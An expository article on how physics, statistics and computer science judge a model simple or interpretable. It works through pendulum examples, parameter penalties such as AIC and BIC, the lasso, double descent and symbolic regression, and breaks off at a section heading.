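# What counts as a simple and understandable model in physics, statistics and computer science

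## What it means to call a model simple or understandable

A model is a rule that turns inputs into predictions. Scientists have long held that when two models account for the same data equally well, the simpler one is better, a preference usually called Occam's razor after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham. But fields differ in what they mean by "simpler". Statisticians tend to count the numbers that a model takes from data. Physicists look for a short equation that follows from few principles. Computer scientists often accept a very large system if its parts are simple. These are only tendencies, since physicists also count adjustable numbers and computer scientists also like short formulas. The differences matter most when people ask for a model they can understand, which has become common now that machine learning produces models with millions or billions of adjustable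 numbers.

### One pendulum, three models

Suppose somebody wants to use the length L of a string, in metres, to predict the period T of a weight swinging from it. The period is the time, in seconds, of one full swing there and back.

A statistician might time a pendulum's swing at several lengths and fit a curve. For strings between 25 centimetres and a metre, the curve T = 0.52 + 2.10L − 0.61L² gives the period of small swings to within one per cent. A statistician would call this curve simple because three coefficients hold everything it takes from the measurements, and would add a fourth only if it improved the predictions.

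A physicist would write T = 2π√(L/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. The formula is short and follows from Newton's laws of motion plus one approximation, that the swings are small. It also works far outside the range of the measurements. For a string of four metres, it correctly gives a period of 4.0 seconds, while the fitted curve gives minus 0.8 seconds.

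A programmer might simulate the pendulum instead. One function computes the weight's acceleration from its current angle. Another uses that acceleration to advance the weight's motion by a thousandth of a second. A short main routine repeats this step until the weight is back where it started, which takes about 2,000 steps for a one-metre string. The calculation is long, but each function is only a few lines, the programmer can test it alone, and the stepping function would also work for a spring or a planet. The program also works for wide swings, where the formula fails. A pendulum released from the horizontal takes about 18 per cent longer than 2π√(L/g) to swing out and back.

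*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function that produces a prediction from an input, given some parameters. This definition covers simulations as well as explicit formulas, so the formula, the fitted curve and the simulation are all models. A parameter is an adjustable number set by fitting to data. L is an input and 2π comes out of the derivation, so neither is a parameter. The fitted curve has three parameters. The formula and the simulation each have one, g, if the experimenter has to find it from the pendulum itself, and none if g comes from elsewhere. Counting parameters therefore does not distinguish the formula from the simulation.

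One can compare the lengths of formulas by drawing each as an expression tree, whose inner nodes are operations and whose leaves are variables and constants, and counting the nodes. The tree for 2π√(L/g) has a multiplication at the top and, further down, a square root above a division, whose leaves are L and g. It has eight nodes if 2 and π are separate leaves, while the tree for the fitted curve has eleven. These totals depend on the choice of primitives, which are the operations and concepts that are given in a description language and count as one unit each. For example, if 2π is a single constant, the first tree has six nodes instead of eight.

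The programmer cares more about composition, the way the parts fit together, than about totals. A model has compositional structure when its parts have separate meanings and the meaning of the whole follows from those meanings and the connections between the parts. For example, the step "compute the acceleration" means something without the rest of the program, while the term 2.10L in the fitted curve means very little without the other two terms.

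### Simple statements and simple worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Simplicity* distinguishes syntactic simplicity, or elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from ontological simplicity, which concerns the number of kinds of thing the theory postulates. Improving one often worsens the other. When nineteenth-century astronomers could not account for the orbits of the known planets, they postulated an unseen planet, Neptune, rather than complicate the laws of motion. The pendulum involves a similar trade-off, since the formula brings in gravity but needs at most one number, while the fitted curve needs three numbers but postulates nothing beyond lengths and times.

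Counting kinds of thing is also difficult, because the result depends on how one divides the world into kinds. For example, a new particle made of familiar constituents may or may not count as a new kind. *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists ten senses in which one theory can be simpler than another, including fewer entities, fewer kinds of entity, common causes, symmetry and fewer adjustable parameters. Galileo thought circular planetary motion was simpler than elliptical motion, but Kepler pointed out that ellipses needed far fewer orbits. The entry raises the possibility that simplicity is a cluster of concepts that different disciplines weigh differently, rather than a single concept.

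The word "parsimony" adds to the confusion, because philosophers often use it to mean that a model postulates few entities, while statisticians use it to mean that a model has few parameters. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction: a scientific model can be parsimonious because it can fit few patterns of data, or because it has few meaningful components. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, is parsimonious in the first sense because it makes extremely precise predictions, but not in the second, because it has many components.

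### Prediction, truth and understanding

People want simple models for at least three reasons: they expect them to predict better, think they are more likely to be true, or find them easier to understand. An argument for one of these reasons doesn't necessarily support the others, and writers on the subject easily switch from one to another.

One argument for simple models is that they can predict better because they are less likely to fit noise. A curve with enough coefficients can pass through every timing of a pendulum, including the stopwatch errors, and it will then predict the next swing badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a version of the argument for rules that sort cases into two classes. Before seeing the data, the learner arranges the candidate rules into groups of increasing flexibility and assigns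 larger penalties to more flexible groups. The learner then picks the rule with the lowest sum of sample error and penalty. With high probability, the chosen rule's error on the sample will be close to its error on new cases, and the guaranteed margin between the two is smaller for less flexible groups. In an example with 100 nested groups, if the best rule is in the 25th, the margin is about half what it would be without a penalty. If the best rule is in the last group, the margin is only slightly larger than without a penalty.

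This policy for learning does not assume that nature is simple, so it can be sensible even when the process behind the data is complicated. But it does not guarantee a good rule. Dubova and colleagues give the example of "no effect until proven otherwise", which is a good starting model for an untested drug if most drugs do nothing, but a bad one for the side effects of aspirin. Under Sterkenburg's guarantee, a learner who has restricted the candidates too much will probably find out, because the error on the sample will be high too. The argument also has little to do with understanding, because it concerns the flexibility of a whole group of rules, while a person would read a single rule. Sterkenburg grants that there is no formal link between that flexibility and the simplicity of any single rule.

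The older reason for preferring simple models is that they are thought more likely to be true. Newton wrote that nature is simple, and he and many of his contemporaries had theological grounds for thinking so. The statistician Harold Jeffreys later argued that simpler laws deserve a higher probability than complicated ones before any data come in. Karl Popper objected that this breaks the rules of probability. A straight line is a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so if the law is a straight line, it is also a parabola, and the line cannot be more probable. Comparing the line only with parabolas in which that coefficient is not zero avoids the contradiction, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, probability theory still gives no reason to assign the simpler law a higher probability at the start.

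In ordinary cases, too, a model can predict well without being exactly true. The formula 2π√(L/g) for a pendulum's period is not exactly true of any real pendulum, because it assumes an infinitely small swing. For swings of 20 degrees to either side, it is off by less than one per cent, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the practical benefits of an elegant theory are easy to see, because people can grasp and manipulate it more readily, but it is much harder to say what practical harm comes from a theory that posits an extra kind of entity. A model with few parameters can still be hard to understand. Dubova and colleagues mention a nonlinear model with a single parameter that can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant, so nobody can say what the parameter means. They contrast it with a model of working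 memory that has thousands of simulated neurons. That model is hard to follow neuron by neuron, but it makes sense to researchers who think of it as a handful of brain areas.

### What "interpretable" might mean

Machine learning researchers usually call an understandable model "interpretable", but for years they used the word without saying what they meant. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that it covers several distinct ideas. Some concern explanations that people construct after the fact for a model they cannot follow. The others are three forms of transparency, by which Lipton means some grasp of how the model itself works.

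*Simulatability* applies to the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, and notes that a large model may still take little work to run. For example, a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, may be enormous even though any single case passes through only a few of the tests.

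*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive meaning. For example, one test in a medical decision tree might pick out the patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150.

*Algorithmic transparency* applies to the procedure that fits the model. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that fitting reaches a unique solution. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of simple units.

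These tests rank the pendulum models differently. Anyone with a pocket calculator can work through the formula, and each letter in it stands for something measurable. The fitted curve is even easier to calculate, and least squares, the standard fitting method, gives a unique answer once there are timings at three or more lengths. But the curve's coefficients are hard to interpret. Taken literally, the constant term, 0.52 seconds, is the period of a pendulum of zero length. The simulation has too many steps to do by hand, 2,000 in all, but every function in it has a clear purpose.

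Lipton mainly disputed the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, because no person can hold it in mind. If its inputs are heavily processed, it is not decomposable, because a weight on an obscure quantity has no intuitive meaning. Lipton cites work on medical records in which linear models needed heavily hand-engineered inputs to come close to the performance of neural networks. Even a weight on a familiar input can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Lipton concluded that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy linear model or a deep decision tree, and that a claim of interpretability means little unless its author defines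 the term.

Researchers still disagree on the definition of interpretability. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, treat interpretation as translating what a model has learned into language that humans understand. Gambhir and colleagues tie interpretability to the model's form alone and use "explainability" for the model's connection to existing scientific knowledge.

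### Where the criteria disagree

Few parameters, short equations and simple parts often go together. Three questions bring out the cases where they do not.

How simple a model seems can depend on the language used to describe it. Plotting the square of the period, rather than the period itself, against the length puts the pendulum timings on a straight line, T² = 4.02L. The statistician now needs one parameter where the earlier curve had three, though the pendulum is the same. Similarly, a circle is r = a in polar coordinates and x² + y² = a² in Cartesian ones. The same problem arises with words. *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics* (2024) recalls an old comparison between an equation of physics and the phrase "it oozes", in which the one judged simpler depends on whether the judge is a physicist. Anyone who prefers simple models therefore has to justify a choice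 of notation or find a measure of simplicity that does not depend on notation. The best-known attempt at such a measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.

Whether a person can understand a simple model without knowing why it holds depends on what the understanding is for. Suppose a computer search through possible formulas returns T = 2.01√L from a pendulum's timings alone. The formula is short and accurate and has one parameter. But it leaves out gravity, so nobody could learn from it that the same pendulum would take about two and a half times as long to swing on the Moon. Before Newton, Kepler's laws similarly described how the planets move without explaining why. Gambhir and colleagues give a current example, the density of dark matter around galaxies. Astronomers have a formula for it and know how each parameter changes the curve,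 but cannot explain why the curve has that shape. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) proposes that scientists who ask for interpretable models really want to fit new findings into existing knowledge, and a short formula may or may not let them do that.

A model that scores as simpler may not be easier for people to understand, because the measure may not count what readers find hard. Dubova and colleagues suggest that a model with many parameters, only a few of which respond to any given input, can be easier to follow than a smaller model in which every parameter responds to every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reports that researchers have not yet settled how to measure the simplicity of explanations of neural networks. Finding out whether people understand simpler models better will take, as well as better definitions, experiments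 in which people work with the models and someone checks what they got right.

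## Few parameters as the measure in statistics

The statistician who fitted a three-coefficient curve to the pendulum timings would have added a fourth coefficient only if it improved the predictions. A closer fit to the existing timings would not by itself show that it did, because an extra coefficient nearly always improves the fit a little. It can never make a least-squares fit worse, since it can be set to zero. Statisticians therefore need to know how much improvement to expect from noise alone.

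### What an extra parameter costs

Suppose each of n measurements is the true value plus a random error with variance σ², and a curve with k coefficients is flexible enough to match the truth. After a least-squares fit, the residual sum of squares (the total of the squared gaps between the data and the curve) is (n − k)σ² on average. If all the measurements are repeated at the same inputs and compared with the old curve, the sum is (n + k)σ² on average. Each coefficient therefore makes the fit look better by σ² and the predictions worse by the same amount. With 100 measurements and σ² = 1, the sum for a curve with three coefficients is about 97 on the old data and 103 on the new. For a curve with 20 coefficients, it is about 80 on the old data and 120 on the new.

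This is the strongest argument for having few parameters, and it doesn't require nature to be simple. Including a coefficient can do harm even when it stands for a real effect, if the effect is so small that leaving it out would add less than σ² to the sum. The argument also allows for bigger models as data accumulate, because the total contribution of a real effect grows with the number of measurements, while estimating its coefficient still adds only σ².

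### Two penalties, two aims

The two best-known formulas for trading fit against parameters are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced in the 1970s, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the maximised likelihood, the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under the model with its best-fitting parameter values. Lower scores are better. With eight or more data points, ln n is greater than 2, so BIC has the heavier penalty.

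AIC is used to choose a model that predicts well. It estimates how much information a scientist loses by using the model in place of the process that produced the data. Akaike showed that ln L overstates how well the model will fit new data by roughly k, for the same reason that the curve in the calculation above fits the old measurements better than new ones. BIC is used to choose the model that is most probable given the data. For large samples, it approximates a comparison in which each model's likelihood is averaged over the possible values of its parameters.

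The two can disagree. When errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, −2 ln L equals n ln(RSS/n) plus a constant, where RSS is the residual sum of squares. The constant is the same for every model of the same data, so it can be left out. Take 100 data points and two candidate models:

| Coefficients | RSS | 100 ln(RSS/100) | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52 | −65.4 | −59.4 | −51.6 |
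| 5 | 49 | −71.3 | −61.3 | −48.3 |

The two extra coefficients improve the fit term by 5.9 but add 4 to the AIC penalty and 9.2 to the BIC penalty. The larger model therefore has the better AIC, and the smaller one has the better BIC. For the larger model to have the better BIC as well, its residual sum of squares would have to be below about 47.4.

Neither result is a mistake, because the evidence for the two coefficients is suggestive but not strong. Two worthless coefficients would bring the sum down from 52 to 49 or lower about six per cent of the time. A scientist who relies on AIC will accept a worthless pair about 15 per cent of the time with 100 data points, and almost as often with a million. With BIC the rate is about one per cent for 100 data points and one in 10,000 for 10,000 data points. Given enough data, BIC will therefore almost certainly find the true model if it is on the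 list. But if the truth is more complicated than anything on the list, with many small effects, AIC usually leads to better predictions.

### Getting to few coefficients

AIC and BIC compare models that somebody has already fitted. With 40 possible inputs there are more than a trillion subsets, which is a lot of models to fit. In 1996 the statistician Robert Tibshirani proposed a shortcut called the lasso, which starts with all the inputs and chooses the coefficients β₁ to βₚ that minimise

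RSS + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₚ|)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Analysts usually choose it by holding back part of the data and checking which value gives the best predictions for that part.

The absolute values in the penalty make some coefficients exactly zero. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, and ordinary least squares gives coefficients of 3.0, −1.2 and 0.4. With λ = 1, the lasso moves each one towards zero by 0.5, stopping at zero, which gives 2.5, −0.7 and 0. The third input drops out because using it would improve the fit by less than the penalty it would add. With the same λ, a penalty on the squares of the coefficients would instead halve all three, to 1.5, −0.6 and 0.2, and keep every input in the model.

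The lasso produces a sparse model, with few non-zero coefficients out of many possible ones. Räz (2024) points out in *ML interpretability* that statisticians use it to make models with many inputs easier to interpret, as well as for prediction. But when two inputs are strongly correlated, the lasso may keep one and drop the other because of small chance differences in the data, so a zero coefficient doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant.

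### One parameter that fits everything

Counting parameters makes sense only if a single parameter can absorb a limited amount of data. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a function that breaks this assumption:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α)

Here x is a data point's position in the list (0, 1, 2 and so on), τ is a whole number the user fixes beforehand to set the accuracy, and α is the only parameter. With the right α, the function reproduces any list of numbers. Boué used it to draw animals, generate small colour pictures of 3,072 numbers each, and produce a recording of a male voice saying "Hello world".

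The trick is easiest to follow in decimals. If the data are 0.37, 0.52 and 0.81, writing their digits in a row gives one number, 0.375281, which begins with the first data point. Multiplying it by 100 and dropping the whole number 37 leaves 0.5281, which begins with the second data point. Doing the same again leaves 0.81, the third.

Boué does this in binary, first rescaling the data to lie between 0 and 1 and rounding each value to τ binary digits, or bits. Multiplying by 2 moves every bit one place to the left, so multiplying by 2^τ brings the next data point to the front. The sine makes the formula smooth, and because it repeats after every full turn, the formula no longer has to throw away whole numbers. Before joining the data, Boué replaces each value y by arcsin(√y)/2π, the fraction of a turn whose squared sine is y. Joining these fractions gives a single number a, and α is sin²(2πa).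 In the formula, arcsin √α recovers 2πa, the factor 2^(xτ) shifts it to the right data point, and the squared sine converts the fraction back into y. With τ = 8, the result always differs from the original value by at most about 2.5 per cent of the data's range.

All the information has moved into α. A thousand data points at 8 bits each need about 8,000 bits, or about 2,400 decimal digits, whereas an ordinary number in a computer program holds about 16. The function also can't predict new data, because the digits of α left after the last data point are unrelated to the data. Boué encoded 95 daily values of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, in about 230 digits. From the 96th day on, the function gives random values within the range of the earlier ones.

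AIC would not detect this. If α has enough digits to bring the residual sum of squares for the 100 data points in the table down to 0.01, the one-parameter function scores about −919, far better than −61.3. Strictly, AIC does not apply here. Its derivation assumes that small changes in a parameter near its best value have small, regular effects on the fit, but in Boué's function changing the 200th digit of α can completely alter a later data point. The example is therefore no reason to distrust AIC for ordinary curves, but it does mean that k is a fair measure of complexity only when something else limits what each parameter can do. Boué suggests using measures based on data compression instead, such as minimum description length, which would also count the digits of α.

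### More parameters than data

Counting parameters can also greatly overstate how much a model will overfit. Deep neural networks often have more parameters than training examples. They can fit the examples perfectly even when the labels are random, yet they predict well when trained on the correct labels. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern called double descent, which they also found in simpler methods. As the number of parameters grows, the error on new data first falls and then rises, consistent with the usual account of overfitting. The error peaks when there are about as many parameters as data points, and then falls again.

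If every parameter fits some noise, the second fall in test error looks impossible. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) reran Belkin's experiments on decision trees, boosting (which adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) and linear regression. They found that the horizontal axis of each graph combined two different ways of adding parameters.

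Decision trees show this most clearly. Belkin's group began with a single tree and added leaves, the end points at which a tree makes its predictions. A tree cannot have more leaves than there are training examples, so to increase the count further they averaged the predictions of several fully grown trees. The error began to fall a second time when they made this switch. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately, using 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Adding leaves to a fixed number of trees made the error fall and then either rise or level off, while adding trees with a fixed number of leaves only reduced it. They could move the peak in the error or remove it by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

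In linear regression the switch is harder to see. Once there are more inputs than data points, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Curth and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to building n combinations of the inputs, where n is the number of data points, and fitting one coefficient to each. Adding more inputs improves the combinations, but the fit still determines only n coefficients.

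All three methods can be put on one scale because each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ. If the outcomes contain noise with variance σ² and the weights are fixed, the noise in the prediction has variance σ²(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²). The *effective number of parameters* is n times the average of s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ² over the inputs where one wants predictions.

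With 100 training outcomes, for example, a model that always predicts their average gives each a weight of 1/100 and has 1 effective parameter. A model that averages the ten nearest outcomes has 10, and one that copies the nearest outcome has 100. For ordinary linear regression, the effective number at the training inputs equals the number of coefficients. The measure therefore still reflects the original reason for counting parameters, which was that they let noise into the predictions.

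When Curth and colleagues plotted the error against the effective number of parameters at unseen inputs, the second descent disappeared and the familiar U-shape returned. Adding trees or surplus inputs had raised the raw number of parameters but lowered the effective number. Measuring at unseen inputs matters because, at the training inputs, a regression that fits perfectly returns each data point's own outcome, so the effective number is always n.

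They left deep networks as an open question. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that much the same reasoning applies there, and calls parameter counting a poor proxy for complexity. Wilson's main idea is that a model can fit almost anything and still have a built-in preference for simple solutions. One example is a polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher powers of x. The fit uses the higher powers only when the data require them, so if the data lie on a line, the fit will be close to a line, however many powers are available. Wilson compared a 15th-order polynomial of this kind with ordinary polynomials of order 2 and 15, on three problems and with varying amounts of data. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the others every time. A 150th-order version could fit pure noise perfectly and still gave reasonable curves for structured data.

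For neural networks, Wilson uses *effective dimensionality*, which is the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + c) over all directions in which the parameters can move. Each λᵢ measures how sharply the training error curves upwards in one direction, and c is a constant. A direction that the data determine precisely adds almost 1, while one that hardly affects the error adds almost 0. With c = 1 and curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01, a model with three parameters has an effective dimensionality of about 1.9. As researchers widened an image-recognition network, its effective dimensionality rose until the network could fit its training data. After that, both the effective dimensionality and the error on new images fell.

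Theoretical guarantees on prediction error need not depend on the number of parameters either. Sterkenburg describes a guarantee in which the penalty depends on the flexibility of a whole group of rules. Wilson favours a version with no parameter count, in which the penalty depends on how much weight the particular rule had before anyone saw the data. One such calculation, for a network with millions of parameters that sorts photographs into ten classes, guarantees an error of at most 16.6 per cent with at least 95 per cent confidence.

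Curth and colleagues say that effective dimensionality cannot explain double descent in linear regression, because it does not fall once there are more parameters than data points, but Wilson shows a linear example in which it does. Both could be right about their own examples, because effective dimensionality depends on c and on the scale of the inputs. Wilson also grants that rewriting a model in terms of different parameters can change how flat its error looks without changing its predictions, and that it is not yet known why larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

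The statistical argument for simplicity holds up if we count effective parameters, but simplicity in this sense is less closely connected with understanding. An average of 500 deep trees can have fewer effective parameters than one of those trees, because averaging cancels noise, yet there is 500 times as much to read.

### Whether parsimony should be the default

The cognitive scientist Marina Dubova and colleagues conclude that scientists should stop treating parsimony as the default and should choose between simple and complex models according to what the model is for. In the Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham's razor* (2025), Dubova said that the usual justifications for parsimony "haven't stood the test of time".

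Their examples come from several sciences. In neuroscience, simple models of brain activity can seem to show oscillations when the activity is only changing slowly across space and time. In genetics, researchers who restrict how traits may vary together can get biased estimates and often misidentify the main patterns. The price of a LEGO set can appear to rise with the minimum age printed on the box, fall with it, or be unrelated to it, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. Climate scientists get better forecasts by combining dozens of different groups' models, some of which contradict one another, than by picking one.

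Biologists have long had such worries. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, wrote in 1988 that Occam's razor is useful in physics but can be "a very dangerous implement in biology". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this to mean that it makes no sense to assume simplicity in a subject as plainly complex as biology. But the argument from noise does not assume that the subject is simple.

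These examples count against parsimony in different ways. In the brain and genetics cases, the problem is a false assumption. AIC and BIC offer some protection against this, because a model with a false assumption will fit badly if there are enough data and a better model is among the candidates. They offer much less protection in the LEGO case. The model that best predicts the price may not be the one whose age coefficient answers the intended question, and no penalty on parameters can show which model that is. The climate example is about forecasting, and Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that scientists have so far used such ensembles mostly for prediction, not for understanding.

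But they also say there is little evidence that complex models do better than models with a few well-chosen variables at predicting whether defendants will reoffend or how children in disadvantaged families will fare.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues from cases like these that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, and that where the stakes are high people should use them instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin reasons that for many data sets a huge number of different models predict almost equally well, and that a larger collection of such models is more likely to include a simple one. In Rudin's best-known example, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use. Rudin and colleagues later argued that noisy outcomes make the collection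 of near-equal models larger. This fits the calculation at the start of this section, because the noisier the data, the more small effects a model should leave out.

By this argument, a simple, accurate model is likely to exist in many cases, but this is not guaranteed for any particular data set, so researchers still have to search for one. The argument is most convincing for tables of meaningful quantities such as age or number of convictions. It is weaker for images, where a pixel means nothing by itself, and for problems such as predicting how proteins fold, where the great recent success, AlphaFold, is a very complex model.

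Rudin's position is closer to that of Dubova and colleagues than it may seem. One strategy that Dubova and colleagues recommend is to fit a complex model first and then compress it into a simple one. Psychologists did something similar when they applied a large machine-learning model to about 40 million answers to moral dilemmas to find out what their simpler theories of moral judgment had left out. The strategy works only if a good simple model exists. The two sides still disagree about whether to look for that model directly. Dubova and colleagues cite studies in which simple models distilled from complex ones captured more than simple models fitted directly to the data.

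### Four kinds of readable model

Even when a simple model exists, counting its parameters reveals little about how a person would read it. Räz compares four kinds of statistical model that are widely considered interpretable, and asks how well a person can grasp what each predicts across its whole range of inputs, whether or not the predictions are true.

In a linear model, a given change in an input always changes the output by the same amount, whatever the values of the other inputs, so anyone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. Still, in experiments, even academic economists have drawn wrong conclusions from a regression with a single input.

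Readers can't infer a decision tree's prediction for one group of cases from its prediction for another, so they have to start from the top and see how the tests divide up the cases. If the tree is small, this is easy even with hundreds of possible inputs, because readers can ignore any input that no test uses. But a tree that is allowed to keep growing can fit any finite data set, and by then it is too large for anyone to understand. The only functions that are both linear models and trees are constants, which give the same prediction for every case.

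Generalised additive models replace each straight line in a linear model with a smooth curve:

f(X) = a + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

A model of blood pressure might have one curve for age and another for weight. Each curve can have almost any shape, but the effect of age cannot depend on weight, so the reader can plot the curves and study them one at a time. A curve may have many coefficients that mean nothing individually, but the reader can understand the model without examining them.

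Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, allow inputs to interact but restrict the shape of the fitted function. They build it from hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a threshold and follow a straight line on the other. The fitting procedure adds hinges and products of hinges, then prunes those that contribute least. The remaining terms can be grouped by the number of inputs they involve. This shows which inputs act alone and which act together, and the terms with one or two inputs can be plotted.

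MARS also shows how hard it is to reduce simplicity to one number. The score used to decide how far to prune has one penalty for using more variables, as in a linear model, and another for making more splits, as in a tree. Räz notes that no theory determines the balance between these penalties, so the analyst has to choose it on practical grounds.

Räz concludes that interpretability varies along at least four dimensions: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how far the effect of a single input departs from a straight line, and how complicated the interactions between inputs are. Deep neural networks do badly on all four. A parameter count mostly tracks the size of the model. The dimensions also trade off against one another. An interaction among five inputs would be very hard to read in most formulas, but a small tree may contain one and remain readable because it represents the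 interaction as a sequence of yes-or-no tests.

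## Short equations as the measure in physics

Physicists also count parameters. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) retells how the young Freeman Dyson showed Enrico Fermi some promising calculations. Fermi asked how many parameters Dyson had to adjust to match the experiments. When Dyson said four, Fermi quoted John von Neumann's joke that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant and a fifth will make it wiggle its trunk.

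Even when a model has only one or two parameters, physicists still care how long its equation is and where it comes from. *Introduction* (Boge, Carretero-Sahuquillo and colleagues, 2023), the opening article of a journal collection on simplicity in science, quotes Einstein's advice to search for "the mathematically simplest concepts and their connections". It also quotes Steven Weinberg, who wrote that physicists demand that principles be simple before taking them seriously. Simple principles do not always give short equations. The equations of general relativity follow from a few principles and fit on one line in the usual notation, but written out in coordinates they become ten coupled equations with many terms.

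### What one can see in a short law

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force F between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

As an expression tree it has eight nodes, the same as the pendulum formula. Its one parameter, G, sets the strength of gravity.

A reader can learn a lot from this formula without computing anything. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Exchanging m₁ and m₂ changes nothing, so an apple pulls on the Earth as hard as the Earth pulls on the apple. The formula contains no direction in space, so an orbit that is possible at one tilt is possible at any other. With Newton's laws of motion and two lines of algebra, the reader can also show that a planet four times as far from the Sun takes eight times as long to orbit it.

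Gambhir and colleagues add that one can predict closed orbits, which return to their starting point, from the form of the law, whatever the value of G. One can also see from the formula that it has limits, because the force grows without bound as r shrinks to zero. A neural network might predict the same forces equally well over some range of distances, but its users would have to test it on many inputs to discover any of this, and they could not be sure that the pattern continued outside the tested range.

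A short law can still have consequences that are not obvious from its equation. Three bodies that obey Newton's law of gravitation usually move so irregularly that astronomers have to simulate them. Gambhir and colleagues note that even a detailed simulation of the universe from first principles does not make it easy to explain why galaxies have the shapes they do.

### Finding the best formula of each length

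Symbolic regression, the automated search for a formula that fits data, quantifies the physicist's preference for short equations, usually by counting the nodes in the expression tree. Most programs search by imitating evolution: they keep a population of trees, change some at random, swap branches between others, adjust the constants and keep the trees that score well. They cannot try every formula, because ten possible symbols already give 100 million strings of length eight. *GESR* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent refinement that uses two trained language models to choose the changes and swaps, which makes the search about a third more efficient.

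A longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, so many programs return several formulas. PySR, an open-source program that physicists often use, returns the best formula it finds at each length, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023). Users can then pick out the *Pareto front*, which consists of the returned formulas that are more accurate than every shorter one.

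Suppose somebody times a pendulum with strings of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 metre and gets 1.01, 1.41, 1.75 and 2.00 seconds. If the search may use only addition, multiplication, square roots, constants and L, the front up to six nodes is:

| Nodes | Best formula | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T = 1.54 | 0.138 | – |
| 3 | T = L + 0.92 | 0.0096 | 1.3 |
| 4 | T = 2.01√L | 0.000079 | 4.8 |
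| 6 | T = √(4.01L + 0.01) | 0.000073 | 0.04 |

No formula with two nodes has a smaller error than the constant. The best one with five nodes, √L + √L, has a larger error than the best one with four, so it is not on the front either.

The score helps to choose one formula from the front. *Automated discovery of interpretable gravitational-wave population models* (2022) defines it as the fall in the logarithm of the error for each added node. One rule is to take the formula with the highest score. PySR also offers a more cautious rule, described in *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025), which takes the highest-scoring formula among those whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest. Here both rules select T = 2.01√L. The six-node formula fits slightly better only because it follows the stopwatch errors, and it predicts a period of 0.1 seconds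 for a string of zero length.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied this approach to the solar system. They trained a neural network on 30 years of NASA data on the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) to predict how each body accelerates. Part of the network computed a force for every pair of bodies. The network was not given the masses, so it had to learn them too. The researchers then ran symbolic regression on 500 of the forces it had computed, and the best formula was Newton's law of gravitation.

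After Lemos and colleagues refitted the masses, the formula predicted the orbits much more accurately than the network it came from. They attribute this to the search's strong bias toward short formulas. They also point out that the formula should work for a whole galaxy, while the network is accurate only for inputs like those it was trained on. This is good evidence for physicists' preference for short equations, but it comes from a case where the right answer was already known to be short. Lemos and colleagues had also built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that no place in space is special, which left much less to discover than Newton had to.

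Symbolic regression can also return a short formula that is wrong. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) analysed a competition in which one task offered 20 variables, only ten of which affected the outcome. The formula with the best combined result for accuracy, simplicity and choice of variables had three terms, but it used two irrelevant variables and left out seven relevant ones.

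### Choosing terms from a library

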